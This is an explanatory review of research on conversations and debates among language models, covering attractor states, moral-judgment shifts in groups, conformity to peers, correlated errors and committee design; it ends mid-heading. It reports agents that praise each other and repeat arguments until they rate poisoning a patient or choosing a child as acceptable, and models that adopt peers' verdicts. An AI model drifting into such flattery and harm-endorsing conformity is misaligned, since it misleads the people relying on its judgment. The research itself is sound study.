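Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers 200 open-ended conversations for each of several models. The bliss state appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onward. Instead, 66% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Claude Opus 4.6's shrank to exchanges of single emoji, while 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation wouldn't end.

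The topics also changed. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those with Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty about its own experience, which is almost the opposite of a stronger claim, but the conversations still ended in a loop.

Spiritual endings have not disappeared altogether. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had copies of six models exchange 60 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached spiritual or symbolic stages. The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to conflict with Anthropic's, but different prompts and definitions could explain this. Anthropic counted one particular kind of ending, with long runs of capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji.

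Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested whether these conversations affected later answers. They placed a finished conversation in a model's history, then asked the model survey questions about the world and gave it requests for dangerous scientific information. The conversations consistently changed the models' answers about the world. They also made the models more likely to respond safely to the dangerous requests, and the spiritual conversations produced the safest responses overall. Drift in a conversation can therefore influence what a model does next, and the influence isn't always harmful, though safer responses don't show that the model's new view of the world is more accurate.

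*models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes two copies of GPT-5.2 that drifted into designing things. They produced numbered drafts of a "Growth Contract" and asked each other for personal details that neither could supply. Their language stayed businesslike even after the work no longer had a purpose.

Giving the agents a topic doesn't remove these habits. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial subjects. Pairs of the same model began much like other pairs, then moved toward a style typical of that model, whatever the subject. Nvidia's Nemotron, for example, expressed growing certainty by repeating slogans.

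To test whether two models ended a debate in separate places, Ko and Geiping represented each reply as a list of 384 numbers that captures its meaning and removed the average for each subject. They then calculated a ratio comparing the distance between the two models' final replies with the scatter of one model's own replies. This ratio is always above 1, so the fact that every model scored above 1 is not a sign of separation, as they treat it. Two models whose replies overlapped completely would score 2 if they were equally scattered. Gemini Flash's score of 4.08 is therefore clear evidence of separation, but Nemotron's 1.50 is not. The repeated runs are more convincing, because selected debates ended in similar places when run three times. The models also still separated when the agents had no assigned side.

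When different models debated, they usually moved toward each other, but not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed relatively little and drew its partners toward its own style, which includes commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. One member's style could therefore spread through a mixed committee, making the replies sound increasingly alike even if the models still disagreed about the question.

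## Do groups of models judge moral questions differently from single models?

Groups of models sometimes judge moral questions differently from single models, but the size and even the direction of the difference depend on how researchers run the discussion. In one study, six models became more willing to accept direct harm to one person for the sake of others after discussing it in groups. In another, committees that included much newer models argued about opinion questions and nearly always kept their original answers.

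### Harming one person to save others

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested whether discussion makes models more utilitarian. Utilitarians judge an act by the total good it produces, while deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would produce more good. Human groups tend to give more utilitarian judgments than individuals.

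In one of the dilemmas, a doctor has no legal way to stop a patient who plans to infect other people with a deadly disease. In the personal version, the doctor considers poisoning the patient. In the impersonal version, the doctor considers pressing a hospital override that will automatically kill the patient. The patient dies either way, but poisoning is more direct.

A single agent wrote an argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three agents took turns giving an argument and a rating for six rounds. Each agent then gave a final rating in private.

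Discussion raised ratings of personal dilemmas by 0.635 on the log-odds scale and had no detectable effect on impersonal ones. An increase of 0.635 multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by e^0.635, or about 1.9. If a lone agent had a 30% chance of rating the poisoning 4 or higher, discussion would raise the odds from 0.43 to 0.81, and the chance to 45%.

The shift varied a good deal between models.

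| Model | Shift on personal dilemmas (log-odds) | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 |

GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three or four, but larger groups did not generally shift further. Across all the models, pairs shifted more than groups of three (0.736 against 0.554).

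This was not group polarization, at least on average. When the models worked alone, their average ratings of personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all on the unacceptable side of the midpoint, so group polarization would have pushed them further down. Discussion may instead have pulled the ratings toward the middle of the scale. That would also explain why ratings of impersonal dilemmas didn't move, if lone agents already rated those near the middle. But at least one discussion went well past the midpoint.

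### From 2 to 7 in one conversation

In that discussion, two agents considered a wartime dilemma. An enemy doctor will kill one of a parent's two children in an experiment and lets the parent choose which. If the parent refuses, the doctor will take both. The agents rated choosing a child at 2 and 3 in the first round, 4 and 5 in the second, and 6 and 6 in the last. In private, one rated it 7 and the other 6.

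The main argument for choosing, that it might save one child, was already in the first message. In the second round, one agent added that choosing could express a parent's love even in terrible circumstances, which it called "moral resilience". After that, the agents mostly repeated these points, praised each other's thoughtfulness and suggested that their ratings might still be too low. They had few new reasons for the later increases and were in effect counting the same arguments twice.

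The agents' prompt set group consensus as the goal. That may be why their ratings converged, but it can't explain the direction, because they could also have agreed on 2 or 3.

### More weight on consequences, or less on rules?

To find out why ratings rose, Keshmirian and colleagues also used dilemmas that vary the consequences of an act separately from the moral rule it breaks. Suppose breaking a promise would save five people in one version and nobody in another. A group that now gives more weight to consequences should become more accepting only of the version that saves people, while a group that now gives less weight to promises should become more accepting of both.

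Human groups give more weight to consequences than individuals do, but about the same weight to rules. People also become less anxious in groups, perhaps because shared responsibility makes it easier to endorse harming someone.

The effect of being in a group varied by model. Gemma 3 groups became more utilitarian only where the act broke no moral rule, while Llama 3.3 groups favoured the greater overall good even when it meant breaking one. Qwen3 and QwQ groups became more likely to favour acting over doing nothing. Qwen2.5 groups hardly changed outside the personal dilemmas.

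These profiles are much less certain than the shift itself. The study made many comparisons, and several of the differences behind the profiles were barely statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper described GPT-4.1 as willing to break rules when the gain was large, while the later version emphasizes its impartial concern for everyone. The earlier version also reported that Llama 3.3 groups became more accepting of some choices with the worst overall outcome, which is lenient rather than utilitarian.

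The wording of the arguments is also consistent with leniency. A program that labels emotions in text found approval in 33% of group arguments and 12% of solo ones. But some of this approval may have been for the other agent's message, since the agents discussing the wartime dilemma kept praising each other.

### Changing who takes part

Changing which models were paired could reverse the shift. In follow-up tests, Keshmirian and colleagues found that judgments shifted 0.29 toward utilitarianism when both agents ran on the same model, but 0.30 away from it when they ran on different models. Pairing models of different sizes produced a shift of 1.40 toward utilitarianism. These results don't support a general claim that groups are more utilitarian, even for these dilemmas.

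They also told some agents to reason as deontologists and others as utilitarians. Pairs of deontologists moved toward utilitarian judgments by 0.377, while mixed pairs moved away from them by 0.323. Both shifts could be a return to the model's usual rating, since two deontologists would probably start below it and a utilitarian partner could raise a mixed pair's average above it. Agents in the persona simulations slipped out of character in a similar way.

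Six rounds of discussion also give each agent more time to think, which might raise ratings even without a partner. To test this, Keshmirian and colleagues had a single model repeatedly criticize and revise its own reasoning, which is close to a control for reflection alone. Their conference poster describes the test but doesn't give its result, so longer thinking could still explain part of the shift.

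### Who was at fault?

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used 1,000 everyday disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. For each post, a model could blame the writer, clear the writer, blame everyone, blame nobody or ask for more information.

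In the simultaneous format, two models gave their verdicts independently. If they disagreed, each read the other's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. Their instructions were to change their verdict if necessary, but not merely to reach consensus.

GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash often did. A model could change its verdict only when the first verdicts differed, so the last column shows each model's changes divided by the number of those disputes.

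| Model (and partner) | Changed its verdict, all posts | Changed its verdict, disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (Gemini) | 0.6% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 (Claude) | 3.1% | 9% |
| Claude (GPT-4.1) | 28.2% | 83% |
| Claude (Gemini) | 34.1% | about 70% |
| Gemini (Claude) | 33.3% | about 70% |
| Gemini (GPT-4.1) | 41.2% | 89% |

The figures for Claude and Gemini together are approximate because the published outcomes for that pair add up to 103%.

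GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient of the three. It cleared the writer in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, compared with about 55% for Claude and just over 50% for Gemini. When it reached consensus with either of them, the shared verdict was therefore usually GPT-4.1's. In this way, a model that rarely changes its verdict can set a group's moral standard even if its arguments are no better than the others'.

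Models sometimes changed their verdicts without reaching agreement. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of its disputes with GPT-4.1, but the two reached consensus in only 290. The small Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more often than any other model, in 45% of posts, but still failed to agree with its partners on 28% to 31% of them, about twice as often as the 70B version.

There was no reflection control, so some of these changes might have happened without a partner. That can't be a large factor for GPT-4.1, which almost never changed, but it could be for Claude and Gemini.

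### Speaking first

GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when the models took turns. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 usually gave the same verdict as Claude, so nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only about 40% ended that early.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted an equation that separates two influences on a model's next verdict. Inertia is the effect of the model's own verdict from the previous round. Conformity is the effect of other models' verdicts, which they measured separately for earlier rounds and the current one. Each number below is the factor by which an influence multiplies the odds of a verdict.

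| Influence | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own previous verdict | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| One peer's verdict in an earlier round | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| One peer's verdict in the current round | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

When GPT-4.1 would otherwise be equally likely to give either of two verdicts, seeing a peer give one of them earlier in the same round raises the probability that it chooses that verdict to 90%. If GPT-4.1 itself gave one of them in the previous round, it repeats that verdict with 89% probability. The same model therefore appears to conform when it sees other verdicts before answering, and to stick with its own when it answers first.

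The equation simplifies a great deal. By its estimate, Gemini was unaffected by peers' verdicts from earlier rounds, but in the simultaneous debates Gemini often switched to GPT-4.1's verdict after reading it. The difference in GPT-4.1's behaviour between the two formats doesn't depend on the equation, because it is clear from the debates' outcomes.

Speaking order also affected the verdicts of three-model groups. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the group cleared the writer of blame in over 70% of posts. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

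### The values behind the verdicts

Models that came to agree on a verdict also came to cite more of the same values. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each explanation with up to five of 48 values. They measured overlap by dividing the number of values two explanations shared by the number that appeared in either. If two explanations have five values each and share three, they score 3/7, or 0.43.

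GPT-4.1 more often cited personal autonomy, consent and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini favoured constructive or empathetic dialogue. The overlap in values rose by 30% to 60% in debates that began with a dispute and ended in consensus, but by only 6% to 17% in those that never reached consensus. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT-4.1's values of personal liberty after changing their verdicts.

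This may not be persuasion, because a model that switches to clearing the writer has to explain its new verdict and can borrow its partner's explanation. Batra and colleagues found that agents had often settled on a new answer before writing any reasoning. In a further test, Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that telling the models to emphasize empathy made them cite it 20% to 40% more but hardly changed how the debates went. The values a model cites are therefore a poor guide to what caused its verdict. The value labels are also subjective. On 100 explanations, the overlap between the model's labels and a human judge's was only 0.53.

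### Agreeing with a message but keeping the same answer

In Qian's debates, models readily changed how much they said they agreed with one another, but they seldom changed their answers. Committees of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions after each member had answered alone. Some committees used only GPT-5.6 Terra, some combined three GPT-5.6 models, and others combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

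At each turn, the software gave the replying member a friendly instruction, a hostile one or no instruction about tone. The friendly instruction was to look for common ground and concede reasonable points. The hostile one was to look for weaknesses and not to agree just for the sake of agreeing. Each range below covers the six combinations of committee type and size.

| Instruction | Replies that strongly agreed with the other member's message |
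|---|---|
| Friendly | 70.7–96.3% |
| None | 64.7–92.4% |
| Hostile | 9.5–19.3% |

The hostile replies differed in content as well as in label. A separate model that saw neither the labels nor the instructions gave the replies the same rating as their writers in 82% to 92% of cases. Yet Qian found that members chose the same option in their first and last answers in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

Mixing models changed the discussion more than the answers. Under hostile instructions, members of committees that combined two models from different companies leaned toward disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% in committees made up of copies of Terra. But members of both kinds of committee switched options in only about 4% to 5% of turns.

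Qian then secretly told some members of the mixed committees to oppose whatever they had just read. The members who received these objections strongly agreed with only 6.3% of them, compared with 50.0% of the messages in the ordinary version of the same debates. But they changed their chosen option in 7.7% of cases, only slightly more than the 6.4% in the ordinary version.

Members often switched options when they fully accepted an objection. When a member strongly agreed with a peer who had leaned toward disagreement, the member switched every time in the committees of GPT-5.6 models and 55% of the time in the mixed ones. These figures come from only 16 to 20 turns for each type of committee.

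In one such switch, Terra was asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable and first chose "not a moral issue", on the grounds that a sexual orientation harms nobody. Inkling replied that people usually understand the question to be about whether same-sex relationships are legitimate, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable". Terra had thought such relationships no worse than others all along, so its reading of the question changed more than its moral view did.

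Members could also become less committed to a position without switching. Qian had the two open models rate their own earlier statements from 1 to 7 after reading either a peer's reply or neutral filler of similar length. In exchanges where both sides kept leaning toward disagreement, the peer's reply lowered Qwen's average rating from 6.74 to 5.81. Inkling's fell only from 6.97 to 6.84.

### Why did some groups move and others stay put?

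In Qian's groups, every member committed to an answer before reading anyone else's. This by itself seems to make a model much less likely to change its answer. Qwen gave its chosen option an average probability of 45.9% when it had seen only the question, and 93.0% once its own answer was in the conversation. In the debates over blame, GPT-4.1 also resisted changing its verdict when it had already given one. In the utilitarian study, by contrast, the second agent read the first one's rating before giving its own.

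Models' positions can also remain stable without early commitment. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) had models play the jury from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone juror gradually wins over the other eleven. Even when the agents took no initial vote, only Llama reached the film's verdict of not guilty, and in only one of three runs.

Keshmirian and colleagues told agents to aim for a consensus, while Qian told them not to change a position merely because they had to report it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested the effect of such instructions directly. When their prompt gave consensus the same weight as a correct verdict, all three models changed their verdicts more often, and GPT-4.1's rate rose most. But the models didn't end up agreeing more often, and GPT-4.1 was still the least likely to change its verdict. When the prompt told models to prioritize convincing their opponent, they changed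 their verdicts less often.

Qian's friendly instruction also encouraged consensus, and it applied to about a third of turns. Even if every change of option had happened in those turns, members would have switched in only about one in six of them. Consensus instructions therefore probably explain some of the contrast, but not most of it.

A seven-point scale can show changes that a choice between fixed options misses. Suppose lone agents call the poisoning acceptable 10% of the time when they must answer yes or no. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 would raise that to 17%, or only about 7 more yes answers in 100. That is close to the share of answers that changed in Qian's debates, although changes there could go in either direction and cancel out. Qwen's lower rating of its own statements also fits this explanation.

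However, the answer format can't be the whole explanation. About half of Qian's questions offered graded answers, such as "mostly agree" and "completely agree", yet few answers changed. Claude and Gemini often changed their verdicts even though they had only five fixed options.

Members of Qian's groups may have kept their answers because they disagreed too little to begin with. They strongly agreed with most messages even without a friendly instruction, whereas models in the Reddit debates disagreed at first on a third to a half of the posts. If two members disagree on 10% of questions, and one of them switches in half of those disputes, 97.5% of all answers stay the same. Answers can therefore be stable overall even if members often switch when they disagree. Still, the forced objections in Qian's experiment gave members something to disagree with, and most of them kept their answers.

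Other groups of models may also have little to argue about. In *Can LLMs deliberate?*, a 2026 benchmark with 1,980 five-agent discussions of topics from citizens' assemblies, the models scored 6.5 for diversity of perspectives, compared with 18.8 for human groups. Their discussions scored almost the same for quality, at 2.94 compared with 2.98 for humans, so a good discussion doesn't necessarily include a wide range of views.

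The type of question is probably part of the explanation, but none of these studies tested the same questions in both kinds of discussion. Only two of Qian's 50 questions ask outright whether something is morally acceptable or justifiable. Others ask how far the United States can trust Japan, or whether American aid to Egypt is mostly military, which has a factual answer. Even small differences between moral questions can matter, since the utilitarian shift appeared when the doctor used poison but not when the doctor pressed a button.

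GPT-5.6 may be harder to sway than older models, but these studies don't establish that. GPT-4.1, an older model, was just as hard to sway in simultaneous debates but easy to sway when it spoke second. Qian tested no older models, and the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the model's effect.

The best-supported explanation is the order in which agents commit to an answer and hear from one another. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen changed that order but kept the disputes the same, GPT-4.1 behaved differently. The other explanations are compatible with this one, and they also apply to the small models that Batra and colleagues tested, which became far more unanimous on moral trade-offs after debate.

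### Is it a mistake to change, or not to?

A move toward utilitarian judgments is an error only if the earlier judgments were better, and philosophers disagree about that. A utilitarian could welcome the doctor's higher rating as the removal of a bias against direct harm, while a deontologist could think the two agents had talked themselves out of a sound objection to killing. Keshmirian and colleagues treat the shift as a safety risk, for example if a medical assistant endorsed harming a patient. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which moral view is right.

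Unchanged answers are no easier to interpret. Models that keep their answers may already have considered every objection, or they may be repeating their first answer regardless of the other models' arguments. They may also be right to ignore an objection that the software prompted another model to raise.

Sometimes a group member has a good reason to change its judgment. The Uehiro Oxford Institute describes a small demonstration in which personas discussed how to allocate scarce ventilators. An intensive-care nurse first voted for a policy that let staff move a ventilator from one patient to another. After a legal adviser explained the possible legal consequences, the nurse voted for a different policy. The adviser had raised a relevant consideration, unlike an agent that merely repeats its partner's points.

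Comparing models with people helps in some cases. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) selected 100 everyday moral judgments on which more than 45 people had nearly all agreed. If a group of models moved away from the human answer on these, that would at least need explaining. But models can reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), four models matched the majority human verdict 86% to 89% of the time, but on questions about duties, the principles that people and models chose overlapped by only 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1.

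The earlier tests for unjustified shifts, which need no answer key, also apply to moral questions. Whether Claude speaks second or third has no bearing on whether someone on Reddit behaved badly, so if the order changes the group's verdict on the same post, at least one verdict is unjustified. If two copies of one model predictably raise their ratings after discussion, that is also suspect, since neither has facts the other lacks. Discussion might have helped them notice something they had missed, but then the transcript should contain a new consideration, and the ratings should stop rising once both copies have taken it into account.

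## Which ways of running a committee reduce shared error and drift?

A committee can go wrong because its members start with the same mistake or because they copy one another once they begin talking. Using different models might prevent shared mistakes, and rules about who reads what and when might prevent copying.

### Do models from different makers make different mistakes?

Committees of different models share fewer errors than committees of copies of one model, but using models from different makers doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. By the formula for the effective number of voters, 30 answers from one model carry as much evidence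 as 1.10 independent estimates, and 30 from different models as much as 1.65. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike in their errors than models from different families.

Larger models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more equally correlated models could not raise that above about 2.6 (1/0.39). The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven. Standard methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they could use the correct answers.

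The "correct" label in that test was the most common choice among 100 people, and a third of the items came from the ones people disagreed on most. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from models interpreting an ambiguous sentence the same way. But the panel counted as only 2.0 voters on a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, so ambiguous sentences can't explain all of the shared errors.

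In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose. An unforeseeable event also makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

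Better models seem to share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong options. The study's regression predicts about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

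Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend, because good models will all be marked wrong on the same items when the key is wrong. Faulty keys probably don't produce most of it, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* identified 5.5% of its items as possible key errors, and removing them changed the models' average error by only about 5%.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) has more encouraging results. Its panel of models from four families was unanimously wrong on none of 530 maths problems and on 6 of 198 hard science questions. Two of the six were not genuine shared errors. In the other four, the models had all used the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

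The type of question may explain why this panel did so much better than Kohli's. A maths problem has countless wrong answers, so models that go wrong separately seldom give the same one, but with three options they can easily do so by chance. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that when a model keeps returning to one wrong answer, extra votes only reinforce the error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports this problem on multiple-choice questions, where models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

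Choosing models for measured differences in their behaviour improves a committee's answers modestly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, and more right answers on nine. On the tenth, a very hard set of questions called Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer right ones, and left more questions unanswered.

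### When mixed models debate

A mixed panel can perform poorly in debate even if it does well by voting, because weak members may mislead strong ones. *The Cost of Consensus* combined five agents from each of two models. These teams did worse than the better model's own team in six of eight comparisons. Qwen agents scored 58.8% on hard maths when they debated among themselves, but a team of Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7%. The one large exception was a team of Llama and Ministral agents, which scored 62.0%, compared with 39.3% for Llama alone and 20.7% for Ministral alone. The length limit may have made Ministral's own score misleadingly low.

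In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li and colleagues found that most teams of different models scored between the worst and best teams of identical agents. Mixing is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best, but someone who does know might do better to use only that model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* is more favourable to mixing and describes it as the factor that most consistently helped in earlier debate research.

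Training can make debates between different models more useful. Liu and colleagues tested their debate training on groups that combined two Qwen models of different sizes and generations. After training, debate raised the group's average accuracy by 5.0 points and helped on all four maths benchmarks. But this training needs problems with known answers.

### Private first answers and varied starts

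If one member speaks first, the others may improve its answer without looking for another. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, observed this among groups of three Llama agents with different expert personas. Having every agent write its own answer before reading the others' raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points on a set of reasoning questions. A stricter version, in which agents saw only the solutions from the previous round and could not otherwise talk, raised accuracy by 7.4 points, but it worked only when the agents decided by voting.

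Both methods made the agents' final answers less alike, but variety alone doesn't explain the gains. Telling agents to be more critical produced about as much variety as the stricter version but improved accuracy by only 1.1 points. Letting agents share their reasoning but not their final answers made the answers more alike and reduced accuracy by 6.4 points.

Private first answers are easy to collect, but they can make agents less likely to change their answers later. In Qian's experiment, Qwen's confidence in its choice rose sharply once its own answer was in the conversation. To keep first answers independent and agents open to revising them, a committee may have to hide who wrote each answer when the discussion begins.

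*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* samples ten answers from one model and starts the debate with five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for a small Qwen model and from 74% to 90% for a small Llama model.

Final accuracy improved less. Debates with varied starts beat a simple vote in 11 of 16 comparisons, but they lost by more than two points with both models on the broadest exam. Selecting varied starting answers also discards useful information about how common each answer was. If seven of ten samples give answer A and the other three give B, C and D, the debate starts with only two of five agents supporting A. The agents must then recognize a good answer from its reasoning.

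### Giving more weight to confident answers

In the counting model described earlier, debate leaves the average belief unchanged because every answer counts equally. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents express more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones and give more weight to confident answers.

Take an agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief is 0.6. It reads one peer, which is right 60% of the time. Suppose a right answer adds 0.8 to its count and a wrong one adds 0.6. The expected belief becomes

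0.6 × 3.8/5.8 + 0.4 × 3/5.6 = 0.607.

The gain depends on how much more confident agents with right answers are than agents with wrong ones, and this difference is often tiny. In the debates where it was only 1.4 percentage points for Qwen agents, this calculation would raise the belief from 0.6 to 0.6005.

The researchers therefore trained agents to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 that matched how often they were right, and to use one another's scores. The fairest comparison is with agents trained to choose the best answer but not rewarded for accurate confidence. With varied starts in both cases, confidence training improved accuracy on average by 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. This is a useful gain from two small models, but the training requires correct answers. Without this training, weighting by confidence could favour the most emphatic member.

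### Hiding who wrote what

An ordinary debate prompt labels one answer as the agent's own and the rest as other agents' opinions. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) replaced these labels with numbers and put the answers in random order. Each agent read one peer's answer, and all the agents in a group were copies of one model.

With the labels visible, Qwen2.5-32B agents that disagreed with a peer on medical exam questions adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept their own 19% of the time. When the labels were hidden, the figures were 51% and 49%. We should expect an even split if identical agents respond only to content, since neither copy is generally more reliable than the other. The labels made agents favour their peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Batra and colleagues found the opposite preference when they swapped labels, so the direction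 of the bias seems to depend on the model or prompt.

Hiding the labels reduced changes from right to wrong answers by 64.3% in the Qwen medical test and changes from wrong to right by only 14.9%. It also needs no training and almost no extra computing power. But in a mixed committee, a model's writing style may still reveal which answer is its own.

Anonymity could also hide useful information about expertise. Choi and colleagues tested this with a doctor persona and a general assistant persona. Agents followed the doctor less often than the assistant on medical questions even when they could see the labels, and hiding the labels reduced both rates by a third. But both personas ran on the same model and were about equally accurate, so the labels didn't reflect a real difference in expertise.

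### Does a committee need a troublemaker?

Committees should avoid having only agreeable members, but appointing a dissenter seems to add little. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) told each agent in a pair to play one of eight roles, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony. They tested every combination on a set of everyday questions.

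| Pair | No instruction | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3-32B | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

The two Qwen agents did worst when both were agreeable. The Qwen and Llama pair did best when both were stubborn, although Yao and colleagues recommend mixing agreeable and stubborn agents. Even the best combinations improved accuracy by only about a percentage point or less, and the best of 45 or 81 combinations will look good partly by luck. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%, higher than any of these pairs.

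This agrees with Qian's opinion debates, in which secretly ordering members to object hardly changed anyone's answer. An appointed dissenter objects whether or not it has a good reason, so the others can't learn anything about the question from the mere fact that it objects.

A separate judge helped more. When Yao and colleagues added one to the Qwen and Llama pair, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 86.5%, and how agreeable the judge was made little difference. Part of that gain probably comes from breaking ties, which two agents can't do by voting. With three debaters, the judge added only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on the same questions.

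A judge can also share the debaters' mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

### Votes, consensus and shorter discussions

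About a fifth of the debate systems in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) require agents to reach a consensus. Kaesberg and colleagues used six sets of questions to compare consensus with voting. Voting averaged 13.2 points higher on reasoning questions, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge questions.

Voting's lead over consensus is much less general than it looks. Two-thirds of it comes from a set of murder mysteries on which the small Llama model failed to follow the instructions in the consensus condition. A larger Llama model did follow them, and the large gap disappeared. On another set of reasoning questions, the two rules differed by only 0.2 points. Voting groups also talked for an average of 3.4 rounds, compared with 1.4 for consensus groups, so the decision rule wasn't the only difference.

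When agents could vote for as many answers as they liked, 59% of discussions ended without a decision, because agents often approved nearly everything. Requiring each agent to choose one answer avoids this problem.

Kaesberg and colleagues also varied the length of the discussion from one to ten rounds. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, despite a jump at the tenth, and to rise slightly with more agents. Choi and colleagues found that the bias from labels grew in the second round, which is another reason to stop early. The case for having each agent read fewer peers is weaker. Choi and colleagues cite earlier studies that support this, but it made no consistent difference in *Debate or Vote*.

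Short discussions may also preserve more ideas. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gave open-ended tasks to agents from five model families. On scientific ideas, debate scored higher than voting for quality (85.6 versus 79.2) but lower for variety (3.29 versus 3.41). The gap in variety was larger on a second task (2.63 versus 2.89). A modified form of debate restored variety with little or no loss of quality.

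### Listening to the member who knows more

Equal voting works poorly when one member has much better information. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck. One agent received the official expert reasoning. The teams' rankings had 56% more error than that agent's own, and 59% more when the teams were told which agent was the expert. Teams did worse when the other members proposed compromises between their views and the expert's. Larger teams made even less use of the expert's knowledge.

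Naming an expert worked better on exam-style questions, where teams combined models with different strengths.

| Questions | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many subjects | 86.5% | 86% | 86% |
| Hard science | 78% | 76% | 83% |
| Short factual answers | 52% | 51% | 60% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% |
| Maths | 73.5% | 63% | 75% |

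Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams consistently fail to match their experts, but on these benchmarks they compare teams with an ideal that picks a correct member whenever there is one. Teams that knew the expert beat the best single model on four of the five sets, although each set had only 100 questions and the smaller differences may be due to chance. The bigger limitation is that the researchers identified the expert for each question from the models' results on that same question. A real committee would have to rely on past performance on similar questions.

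### Scepticism blocks good arguments too

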